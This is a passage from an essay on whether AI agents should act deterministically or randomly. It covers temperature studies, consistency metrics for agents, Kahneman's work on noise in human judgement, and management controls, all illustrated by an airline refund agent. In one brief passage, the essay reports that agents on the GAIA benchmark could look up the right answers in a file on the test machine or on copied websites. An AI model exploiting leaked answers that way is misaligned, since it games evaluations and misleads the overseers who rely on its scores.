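The result can fail when the agent doesn't know its state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) prove this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* with an example that can be pictured as two rooms, each with a red door and a blue door. In the first room, the red door pays $1 and leads to the second room, while the blue door costs $1 and leads back into the first. In the second room the colours are reversed, so the blue door pays $1 and leads to the first room, while the red door costs $1 and leads back into the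 second.

With γ at 0.9, a robot that can see which room it is in earns $1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = $10. If it tossed a coin for its first door only, its expected total would be $9, the average of $10 for the right door and −1 + 0.9 × 10 = $8 for the wrong one.

Now suppose the rooms look identical and the robot has no memory. A deterministic robot must always choose the same colour. If it starts in the first room and always picks red, it earns $1, moves to the second room, and then pays $1 at every step for ever. Its total is 1 − 9 = −$8, which is the best a fixed rule can do. A robot that tosses a coin at every step picks the right door half the time and breaks even on average. The gap between the two grows without limit as the stakes rise above $1.

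But a robot that remembers the last colour it chose can alternate. At worst, it picks the wrong door first and the right one every time after that, which gives −1 + 9 = $8. Alternating is deterministic and does much better than flipping a coin, so randomness helped the robot only as a simple substitute for remembering its last choice. *Learning Policies with External Memory* likewise treats memory as the alternative to a random policy for an agent that can't see everything it needs.

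An AI agent normally has that kind of memory, because the model reads everything the run has gathered so far. The refund agent also differs from the robot in that it decides each case only once. Even if it can't tell two kinds of case apart, choosing between approval and refusal by coin toss gives the average of the two results, so either always approving or always refusing those cases is at least as good. This changes if someone is studying the agent's decisions in order to beat it.

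### Unpredictable to an opponent, repeatable for the operator

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Ann wins $1 from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins $1 from Ann if they don't. If Ann always shows heads, Bob will notice and show tails. Any other pattern that Bob can work out, such as alternating, also costs her $1 a round.

Suppose instead that she shows heads with probability p. Her expected winnings per round are

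p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if Bob shows heads

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p if Bob shows tails

One of these is the negative of the other, so unless both are zero, Bob can choose the one that loses Ann money. Both are zero only when p = 1/2. If Ann shows heads 60% of the time, Bob can show tails every time and win an average of 20 cents a round. If she flips a fair coin, she breaks even on average, whatever Bob does and however long he has watched her.

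The airline plays a similar game against people who forge hospital certificates. It can't phone the hospital about every claim, and if it phones only about claims over $400, forgers will ask for $390. Checking one claim in ten at random works better.

Ann and the airline only need their opponents to be unable to predict them, which doesn't require randomness. The airline could have a program combine each booking number with a secret key, scramble the result into a number from 1 to 10, and tell a clerk to phone whenever the number is 1. Forgers couldn't tell which claims the clerk would check unless they had the key. A year later, an auditor could use the key to reproduce the list and see whether the clerk skipped anybody. The scrambling must be strong enough that nobody can work out the key from past checks, but cryptographers know how to do that.

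The secret key does the same job as a seed. The program is deterministic for anyone who holds the key but looks random to everyone else.

This distinction removes much of the conflict between advocates of variation and advocates of repeatability. *Stochastic CHAOS* attacks Thinking Machines Lab's work on repeatable servers under the slogan "deterministic inference kills". It argues that a language model computes probabilities for many possible answers, and that allowing only one hides the model's uncertainty and its rare dangerous outputs, and prevents it from trying several lines of reasoning. These objections apply to running a model at temperature zero. The paper's definition of strict determinism excludes sampling, but on a repeatable server that samples from a seed, an operator can draw a thousand different answers and reproduce every one.

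*Stochastic CHAOS* proposes a weaker goal, distributional reproducibility, in which individual answers may differ but their frequencies stay the same. That would help the airline's testers, but knowing that the refusal rate had stayed at 20% would be of little use to a passenger.

Randomness in the refund decision itself can help a forger. If the agent rejects a false certificate in 80% of runs and the forger can submit it ten times unnoticed, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

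### Learning by trying things

An agent that always repeats whatever has worked best so far may never find anything better. If its first search of the booking records goes well, it may never discover that searching the medical rules would have been quicker. Singh and colleagues note that Q-learning, a standard method of learning the Q* values by trial and error, is sure to find them only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

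The agent has to explore, but it could try the actions in rotation. Random choice is popular because it is simple and doesn't require a list of what the agent has already tried.

Language models can also explore too little at temperature zero. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that Centaur, a model trained to predict human choices, became significantly more repetitive at that setting. It still learned about as well as people on average, but its scores fell into two clusters. Most of the paper's other findings were the same at temperature zero.

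For the airline, exploration belongs in testing, where engineers can try different instructions and tools on old letters without refusing a real passenger.

### Does sampling make a model better?

Temperature zero doesn't guarantee a model's most probable answer, let alone its best. Suppose a model gives one opening word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. The most likely continuation has a probability of 0.3 after the first word and 0.9 after the second. Temperature zero picks the first word and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, missing one with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this word-by-word method myopic. Sampling at temperature 1 produces each complete text with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

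On many tasks, temperature makes little difference. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent open models on 1,094 questions at temperatures 0 and 1. The share of questions on which a model recalled everything required differed by less than half a percentage point between the two settings. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that temperature barely affected two Gemma 4 models on engineering problems, although the weaker ministral-3 fell from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at temperature 1.

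Sampling does more harm when a task requires exact copying of structure. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), which tested how well models convert nested expressions into text and back, Phi-4's accuracy fell from 35.7% at temperature 0 to 13.9% at temperature 1. Accuracy fell most on the most deeply nested expressions, presumably because one badly sampled token can ruin the whole expression.

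The best evidence for sampling comes from models that get stuck repeating themselves. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested models that reason at length before answering on competition mathematics problems. At temperature zero, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B repeated a passage at least 20 times in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for its larger teacher model.

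To find out why, they trained small models on a maze-like puzzle in which five paths lead from a central point and one reaches the goal. In the training examples, the move from the centre was to take the correct path with probability 0.7 and to go back to the start with probability 0.3. The models could not learn to recognise the correct path, so the best they could do in training was to divide the 0.7 equally among the five paths, giving each 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, is then the most likely move, and at temperature zero the model makes it again and again. Sampling breaks the loop, but the model still has to guess which path is correct.

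Higher temperatures also largely removed the loops on the mathematics problems, but the small models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature "a stopgap rather than a holistic solution". A model that had learned the task properly would need less randomness.

Agents can get stuck in the same way. In *GPTNT* (2026), pairs of agents cooperated in a bomb-disposal game, and in early trials at temperatures of 0.3 or below, models kept repeating useless thoughts and actions. *GPTNT* concludes that some randomness is "a functional requirement for the task", but this finding is limited to those models in that game. A programmer could also have the surrounding software detect and block repeated actions, much as the two-room robot could remember its last door.

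Damage to a model can make loops more common. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) compressed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to two bits per stored number. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.6 cut the share of looping answers from 28.8% to 18.0% and improved accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. A smaller model, compressed in the same way, failed at both settings. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), sampling reduced the number of runs that degenerated into repetition from 34 to 22 per 1,000, but the model's tool-use score hardly changed.

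The largest comparison concerns a task close to the airline's. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models on questions about sets of documents at four temperatures, with eight runs for each setting. Some questions asked about people or details that were not in the documents, so any specific answer was invented. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases. But most models invented fewer answers at higher temperatures, and some failed to stop generating text up to 48 times as often at temperature zero as at temperature 1. An airline that used temperature zero to read certificates might get more correct dates but also more invented ones.

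No single temperature suits every model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested two models as agents at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. One did best between about 0.85 and 1.0, and the other at 0.55. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), companies that release reasoning models usually recommend a temperature between 0.6 and 1, partly to prevent loops. An operator who can choose the temperature should test several values on its own cases. It can still fix the seed at any temperature if the server supports one.

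### Many attempts and one good checker

Variety is much more useful when somebody can try many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. At temperature zero on a deterministic server, all 100 attempts would be identical, so repeating the attempt would not improve the chance of success.

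*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) measured this with four small Qwen models on tests of mathematics, programming and social reasoning. For the one model examined closely, average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, which agrees with the studies that found little effect. Temperature made a difference when a problem counted as solved if any of 1,024 attempts was right. On the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics contest, that model solved 18 at temperature 0.6, and 22 when the researchers pooled attempts from temperatures between 0 and 1.2. Across all models and tests, pooling added an average of 7.3 percentage points.

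Pooling also used about twelve times as many attempts, but the extra attempts alone don't appear to explain the gain. When the team made 13,312 attempts at a single temperature, the model solved no more problems than it had in the first 1,024. The results for individual problems are less convincing. The model solved one problem twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9, but if the true success rate were the same at both settings, it would still fail every attempt at 0.9 about 14% of the time.

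Wu and colleagues could pick out the rare successes because they already knew the right answers. A programmer with a good set of tests can likewise discard 99 faulty programs and keep the one that works. Floyd's rule that one success is enough suits such work. The airline has no quick way to test a refund decision, so it would still have to choose among a hundred varied decisions. It could pick the most common one, but that would discard a right decision that appeared in only two runs out of a hundred.

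### When consistency is unwelcome

The strongest practical objection to removing variation is that some work needs it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) answer this in an appendix to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton paper that measures agents' consistency, among other things. They agree that a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but suit its purpose poorly. An agent that tries different routes may also cope better with an unexpected obstacle, and training for consistency could discourage the exploration that helps a model find new strategies.

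They answer that operators should decide which measures matter for their own use, and ignore or give less weight to the others. They consider consistency essential for an agent that writes code in an automated pipeline. Their example of harmful inconsistency is an airline agent that approves a refund in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two. They ran their tests at temperature zero where they could, and acknowledge that they may therefore have overestimated how reliable agents are when the best results require a higher temperature.

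This answer seems right, though it includes an unnecessary concession. Someone who asks for ten slogans wants them to differ, and a deterministic agent can write ten different slogans in a single run. If she wants new ones the next day, the software can use a new seed and save the old one. The refund agent could vary the wording of its replies in the same way, with a new seed for each passenger, and an engineer could still reproduce any letter that led to a complaint.

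## How much agents vary, and how much people do

An airline that wants consistent refund decisions needs to measure how much its agent's decisions vary. An agent that approves the same request in eight of ten runs scores fairly well on some measures and poorly on others. To compare the agent with its clerks, the airline also needs figures for the clerks, which are much harder to get.

### Scoring eight out of ten

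Suppose the hospital certificate entitles the passenger to a refund, so that approval is the correct decision, and take the ten runs at face value. The agent's success rate, p, is then 0.8. Two runs agree if both approve or both refuse, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

If two passengers sent this same letter, they would get different decisions about one time in three.

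Rabanser and colleagues use a score called outcome consistency. They compare the variance of the results, p(1 − p), with the largest value it can have, which is 0.25 at an even split:

1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if all its runs end the same way and 0 if they split evenly. The refund agent scores 0.36. The airline agent that approves a refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04.

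Another measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of a task. If runs are independent, pass^3 for the refund agent is 0.8³ = 0.512. The airline gets about three hospital cases a day, so if they were all like this one, the agent would wrongly refuse at least one refund on about half of all days.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) estimate pass^k as the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If eight of ten runs succeed, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, which gives 0.47. This is a fairer estimate than the 0.512 obtained by cubing the success rate of 0.8, because cubing a rate from a small sample tends to overstate the result.

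| Success rate | Chance that two runs agree | Outcome consistency | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An agent that refuses every passenger with a valid request is perfectly consistent, so outcome consistency means little without the success rate. The success rate is also incomplete on its own, because it doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs on every task has a pass^3, the chance of succeeding in all three of three runs, of 0.51. An agent that always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth has the same success rate but a pass^3 of 0.80, and its operator can learn which tasks not to give it.

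### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where they could set it. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser's team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

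Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence, rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier on τ-bench's airline tasks because they are more structured.

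The project's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has the same newest models as the paper, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The dashboard's scores for outcome consistency range from 0.55 to 0.87. These are slightly too high because five runs cannot split evenly between success and failure. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. The corrected scores imply that two new runs of the same task would agree on success or failure about 72% of the time for the least consistent agent and 92% for the most consistent.

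The four most accurate agents also have the four highest consistency scores, which is more encouraging than the small rise in overall reliability. But the least accurate agent, which succeeds 16.7% of the time, scores 0.80 for consistency, higher than ten of the others. It must have failed many of the same tasks in every run.

The study's preprint reported much lower consistency figures because its formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree, even if four of them succeeded. Four readers spotted the mistake. Princeton also found that agents on GAIA could look up the right answers, in a file on the test machine or on websites that had copied them, and blocked those routes before the final tests.

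Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They think larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The agents were also more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. On the dashboard, scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for using the same mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for using the same sequence.

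Models that do the same job can differ greatly in consistency. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four models judge which of two answers to a question was better, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict between runs 0.13% of the time, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 5% to 10% of the time. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at all. Those comparisons were therefore roughly one in eight of the total.

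Those changes mostly averaged out. Gemini picked the same leading models in all ten runs, even though individual verdicts changed. An airline's monthly approval rate could likewise stay steady while its decisions on individual passengers changed from run to run.

### The same request in other words

Repeated runs use identical text, but real passengers seldom word the same request identically. Rabanser and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, so "Cancel my subscription" might become "end my plan". They then divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, capping the score at 1. The scores on the dashboard range from 0.76 to 0.96, so the agent most sensitive to rewording lost about a quarter of its accuracy.

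Agents handled broken tools better than rewording. When the researchers made tools and logins fail at random with 20% probability, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. Only two kept that much after a rewording. An airline that tests its agent against database failures but tries only one wording of each letter could be testing the smaller risk.

The rewording score probably understates the problem for passengers, because it measures only the net loss of accuracy. If a new wording turned 50 right decisions into wrong ones and 50 wrong decisions into right ones, the agent would still score a perfect 1, although 100 passengers would have got a different answer. The airline would notice only if it compared the decisions on each letter.

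### Which differences matter

An agent's runs can also differ in ways that don't affect the result. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tried to separate these differences from harmful ones by running six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a colleague's address and emailing her about a meeting. All 1,140 runs were at temperature 1. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the model. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3.

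Yagubyan scored each pair of runs on their choice of tools and on their arguments, the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool. For tools, he counted the calls that would have to be added, removed or replaced to turn one run's list into the other's, divided that count by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. If one refund run opens the booking, opens the medical rules and decides, and another does the same but skips the rules, the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. For arguments, he divided the number of matching details by the number of distinct details in the two calls. If both runs search for the same surname but one writes the date as "3 March" and the other as "03/03", the two date formats count separately, so one of three details matches and the score is 0.33.

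The average was 0.87 for the choice of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. When runs diverged, they did so in the first two steps 60% of the time. Their final messages were identical less than 5% of the time, which supports Schmid's warning against comparing replies with one expected text.

Agents failed more often when their choice of tools varied between runs. When a model's runs on a task scored at least 0.90 for tool similarity, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% when they scored lower. Variation in the arguments passed to the tools had no significant link with correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that it is benign. Yagubyan also concludes that an operator can look for likely failures without knowing the right answer, by comparing an agent's first two tool calls with those of a reference run.

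Part of the link with tools is built into the marking, though, because a run failed automatically if it skipped any tool the task required. The marking checked only the important arguments and accepted various ways of writing them.

The finding about arguments would also be dangerous to apply to refunds. If the agent records its decision by calling a tool named "decide" and filling in "approve" or "refuse", two runs with opposite decisions can call exactly the same tools. The refund amount is an argument too. Most of the harmless differences Yagubyan found were in arguments such as search phrases and the wording of messages. The airline has to decide which arguments later steps depend on, as Mandl and colleagues recommend, and require only those to match.

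Vague requests produced more variation than clear ones. For requests such as "What should I focus on this week?", the score for arguments was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for the other tasks. Yagubyan found that the clarity of the request made more difference than the choice of model, and advises operators to clarify their instructions before switching models.

### Tasks an agent can do, but not every time

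Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues studied agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. On about 42% of tasks, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

They then made small cosmetic changes to the screen and, separately, rewrote the instructions to define success more precisely. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

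| Model | One run | All three runs | All three, screen changed | All three, clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

GPT-5 solved 45.4% of the tasks three times in a row. If it had the same 57.6% chance of solving every task, it would have done so on only 19% of them. The actual figure was higher because GPT-5 nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others. An operator who finds out which tasks fall in between can concentrate checks on them.

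Clearer instructions helped all three models, though Kimi gained little. The researchers wrote the instructions using the program that marked the results, so some of the improvement may come from telling the agent how it would be marked. The result is still useful, because an airline whose policy says "refund in cases of hardship" and whose supervisors then mark refusals as mistakes has the same problem, and can solve it by writing down what the supervisors expect. Kimi improved much more when a simulated user told it what was wrong with a failed attempt and let it try again, up to five times. It then solved 63.4% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 49.6% when it was told only that it had failed.

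Removing randomness from the model helped less reliably. The researchers ran three smaller open models at temperature zero on a server with batch-invariant arithmetic. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three models still solved some tasks in one run and failed them in another, presumably because the computer they were operating did not behave identically each time.

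### Errors that repeat and errors that change

Statisticians divide error into a part that is the same in every run and a part that changes:

error = bias² + variance

If an approval by the refund agent counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the correct answer is 1 and the average decision is 0.8. The bias is 0.2, which squares to 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. They add up to an error of 0.20, which is also the share of runs that go wrong. Variance accounts for 80% of that error. An agent that had misread the medical rule and refused every time would have an error of 1, all of it from bias.

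For decisions that are simply right or wrong, variance's share of the error is the chance that repeating a wrong run would give the right answer. A second run would correct four out of five of the refund agent's mistakes, if anyone knew which decisions to repeat. Repeating the run would never correct the mistakes of an agent that had misread the rule.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured what share of error came from variance for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The models answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and repaired software, generally with at least 30 samples for each question. The share grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

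Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty might explain the whole pattern. To check, the researchers split each question's samples into those with longer and those with shorter reasoning than usual. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer samples, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Yet when the researchers instructed models to reason for longer, variance's share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may be a sign that the model has not settled on an approach, and cutting it short would not necessarily make an agent steadier.

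Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. As model size increased, variance accounted for a smaller share of the remaining errors on easy questions, but its share stayed level or grew on the hardest ones. The researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. They predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

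That prediction goes well beyond the measurements. Variance can make up a larger share of the error even as it shrinks, if bias falls faster, and this happened with the larger models on hard questions. For the multiple-choice questions, each sample also had a different set of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance came from differences in input. The tasks also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias could dominate where developers have trained a model towards a badly chosen goal. Similarly, a mistaken rule in the airline agent's instructions would produce the same wrong refusal in ten runs out of ten.

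The paper's only evidence about people comes from a survey. One group of volunteers ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how coherent their behaviour was. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Because the survey measures people's opinions of others, it provides little evidence of how often someone such as a clerk changes her mind.

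### How much people vary

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the same equation for human judgement, with "noise" in place of variance. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he traces his interest in the subject to an insurance company where underwriters, who set the price of policies, had judged the same cases. Executives expected their figures to differ by about 10%, but they differed by about 55%.

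Kahneman and his co-authors measured such differences by dividing the gap between two people's figures by the average of the two, Collins explains in *Noise*. On that scale, prices of $200 and $400 differ by 67%, and prices of $1,450 and $2,550 differ by 55%. They examined ten kinds of decision at two financial companies and found average differences of between 34% and 70%. Experienced staff did not seem to differ any less.

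These figures compare one person with another, whereas repeated runs compare an agent with itself. Kahneman considered these separate phenomena and was mainly interested in differences between people. The distinction may not matter to a passenger. Suppose that 16 of the airline's 20 clerks would always approve her refund and the other four would always refuse it. Each clerk is consistent, but if the airline assigns letters at random, she has the same 80% chance of a refund as with the agent.

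The supervisor would care a good deal, because he could give all 20 clerks the same letter, find the four who misunderstood the rule, and explain it to them. The agent has no equivalent of those four clerks, because any of its runs might refuse.

There is less evidence on how consistent individual people are. Over three months, Grimstad and Jørgensen asked seven experienced software professionals to estimate how much work 60 programming tasks would take. Six of the tasks came up twice, and a person's two estimates for the same task are widely reported to have differed by 71%. If that is a percentage of the smaller estimate, it is roughly the difference between 10 hours and 17.

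Collins calls that figure a median, while Grimstad and Jørgensen describe their figure as a mean, which a few wild estimates can push up. Seven people each estimated six tasks twice, giving only 42 pairs of estimates. Collins also reports a correlation of 0.7 between the first and second estimates, so people were fairly consistent about which tasks were larger, even when the hours changed.

Pathologists who saw the same biopsy twice also gave noticeably different assessments of its severity. Collins notes that an article by Kahneman and colleagues in *Harvard Business Review* gives the correlation between their two judgements as 0.61, but reads the figure in the original study as 0.63, a difference too small to matter.

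### Repeat tests in medicine

Medicine is one of the few fields in which researchers have recently tested models this way. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (July 2026) asked three chatbots 150 patient questions about breathing and lung problems, then asked them again about ten days later. Respiratory doctors compared each pair of answers, ignoring differences in wording that would not change what the patient did. ChatGPT-5.5 was consistent on 94.0% of questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 89.3% and Grok 4.1 on 84.7%.

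Outright contradictions were rare, with one for ChatGPT, three for Gemini and five for Grok. Most of the other inconsistent pairs differed on points such as how soon the patient should see a doctor. Xiao and colleagues used the public websites, so the companies may have changed the models or their settings between the two rounds, and the researchers do not attribute the differences to chance alone. The cause makes no difference to a patient, but the figures may reflect changes to the service as well as variation in the model itself.

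The doctors found 88.0% of ChatGPT's first answers clinically acceptable, 81.3% of Gemini's and 74.0% of Grok's. All three chatbots therefore gave consistent answers more often than acceptable ones, and two consistent answers could both be unsafe.

Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, found a wider gap. They had four models mark 122 patient case summaries written by medical students, five times in a row at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its own marks almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.99 out of 1 for consistency, but even with the most helpful prompt it matched the experts' marks only 71% of the time. Mistral Large varied slightly more but matched the experts 77% of the time. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, was the least consistent, the opposite of the pattern at Princeton,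 so an operator can't assume that choosing a small model will reduce variation.

### Why few comparisons are fair

We can't tell whether chatbots are steadier than pathologists by comparing 94% with 0.63, because the first figure is the share of answers that stayed the same and the second is a correlation. If a programmer doubled all her estimates on the second day, the correlation between the two sets would be 1, even though every estimate had changed. The tasks also differ, since it is easier to give the same answer twice when there are five levels of urgency to choose from than when the answer can be any number of hours.

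Even within a single study, figures for people and machines may not be comparable. The two doctors who marked the chatbots' answers for Xiao and colleagues agreed closely about which were acceptable, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The corresponding score for ChatGPT's two rounds of answers was 0.78. But the doctors were marking finished answers with a detailed guide, while ChatGPT was answering the patients. The doctors did not answer the same 150 questions themselves, let alone answer them twice. Stadler and colleagues' experts also marked each summary only once, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

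A clerk may remember a letter, so retesting her soon afterwards can make her seem more consistent than she is. Grimstad and Jørgensen reduced this problem by mixing the repeated tasks with 54 others over three months. Tests of agents that keep no notes don't require such precautions, which is one reason there are many more figures on how much agents vary.

The test conditions can also favour the agent. For example, Yagubyan's simulated tools never varied, whereas clerks may have to handle letters at the end of a long shift.

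The airline could run a fairer test on its own cases. It would take 50 old letters, make a second version of each with a different name and booking number, and put both versions into the clerks' ordinary work several weeks apart. The agent would decide the same hundred letters. The airline could then compare how often each clerk and the agent decided both versions the same way, and how often two clerks agreed with each other. Fifty pairs would be enough to reveal only a large difference.

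### Noise as a fault

The argument for accepting variation in agents assumes that organisations already get dependable results from people whose work varies. Kahneman's findings support the claim that people vary better than the claim that the results are dependable. The insurance executives thought the difference was about 10% when it was 55%, so they had never decided to accept a difference that large. Kahneman was most struck by how little people knew about the noise in their own organisation, and an organisation that doesn't know how much its decisions vary can't say that they are dependable.

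Kahneman and his co-authors define noise as unwanted variability and aim to reduce it. For simple judgements, he suggests asking whether a rule or a checklist could replace the person. For complex ones, he would have people follow a more disciplined procedure before they reach an overall view. On this account, the way organisations treat variation among staff is a mistake, so it is a poor model for managing machines.

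The same interview gives some support to the comparison with staff. Kahneman says that "wherever there is judgment, there is noise", and that nobody can remove it completely without handing decisions over to rules. He also thinks variety is valuable among film reviewers, in creative work, and in teams whose members contribute different expertise. He objects to variation in organisations that ought to speak with one voice, and an airline deciding on refunds fits that description quite well.

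People also resist attempts to make them uniform. American judges disliked the sentencing guidelines meant to reduce differences between them. When the guidelines became advisory in 2005, the noise returned to roughly its earlier level, and the judges were happier. An organisation may reasonably put up with some noise to keep staff who value their independence, but that reason does not apply to agents.

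Kahneman's definition also requires more than repeatability. If a deterministic agent decides differently on two letters that describe the same case, the airline's decisions are still noisy, and running the agent ten more times on either letter would not reveal it.

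## Which methods of managing people work on agents

An airline can reduce noise in its clerks' refund decisions by writing procedures, putting new clerks on probation, inspecting a sample of files, asking for second opinions, dividing up duties, paying bonuses and dismissing people. Each method relies on some trait of the worker that an agent may not share. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls management structures designed for people a reasonable starting point for agents, but notes that they are built around human constraints.

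### What each kind of control assumes

The management scholar William Ouchi, in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), sorts controls by what an organisation knows about its own work. In his example of a tin-can plant, managers know exactly which steps produce a good can, so they can prescribe the steps and watch whether workers follow them. Nobody can write down how a fashion buyer picks dresses that will sell, but a boutique can measure her sales and leftover stock. Managers of a research laboratory can't prescribe the steps to a discovery and may wait decades to learn what it was worth, so they have to choose people whose long training has given them the right values. Ouchi calls this arrangement a clan.

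Managers who prescribe the steps rely on workers to follow orders and accept being watched. Ouchi thinks close monitoring offends people's sense of autonomy, so they do only what they must and then need even closer supervision. Logging an agent's every step does not have this effect.

Measuring output works only if somebody acts on the measurements. A retail buyer whose dresses don't sell will order different ones, or her manager will tell her to. The method also works with an agent, but an engineer has to act on the results.

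A clan depends on members who share lasting values and seldom leave. Developers train models towards certain values before selling them, much as medical schools certify doctors for integrity as well as skill. But Ouchi warns that clans cannot cope with turnover and that, because they monitor so little, they can drift far off course before anyone corrects them. A provider can replace the airline's model without notice, so the airline would be unwise to rely on the model's values alone. It also doesn't need to, because it knows the steps of a refund about as well as the plant knows how to make cans.

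### Written procedures

Ouchi describes organisations that write rules for 90% of events and leave the rest to a supervisor, which works if the worker notices when a case falls outside the rules. Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, doubts that agents can be relied on to notice. A conscientious employee may hesitate or object when a formally correct instruction makes no sense for the organisation, but an agent often will not. A procedure for an agent therefore needs an explicit option for cases that don't fit, such as "unclear" on the refund form.

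Agents also need more in writing than clerks do. A new clerk might learn from colleagues that the airline never argues with a bereaved passenger, but an agent has only its training and the text it receives. Clearer instructions made computer-using agents more consistent in tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega's team, so written procedures are worth the effort. But an agent may still fail to follow them, as PocketOS discovered, so the airline should put any step that must always happen into code.

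### Probation and dismissal

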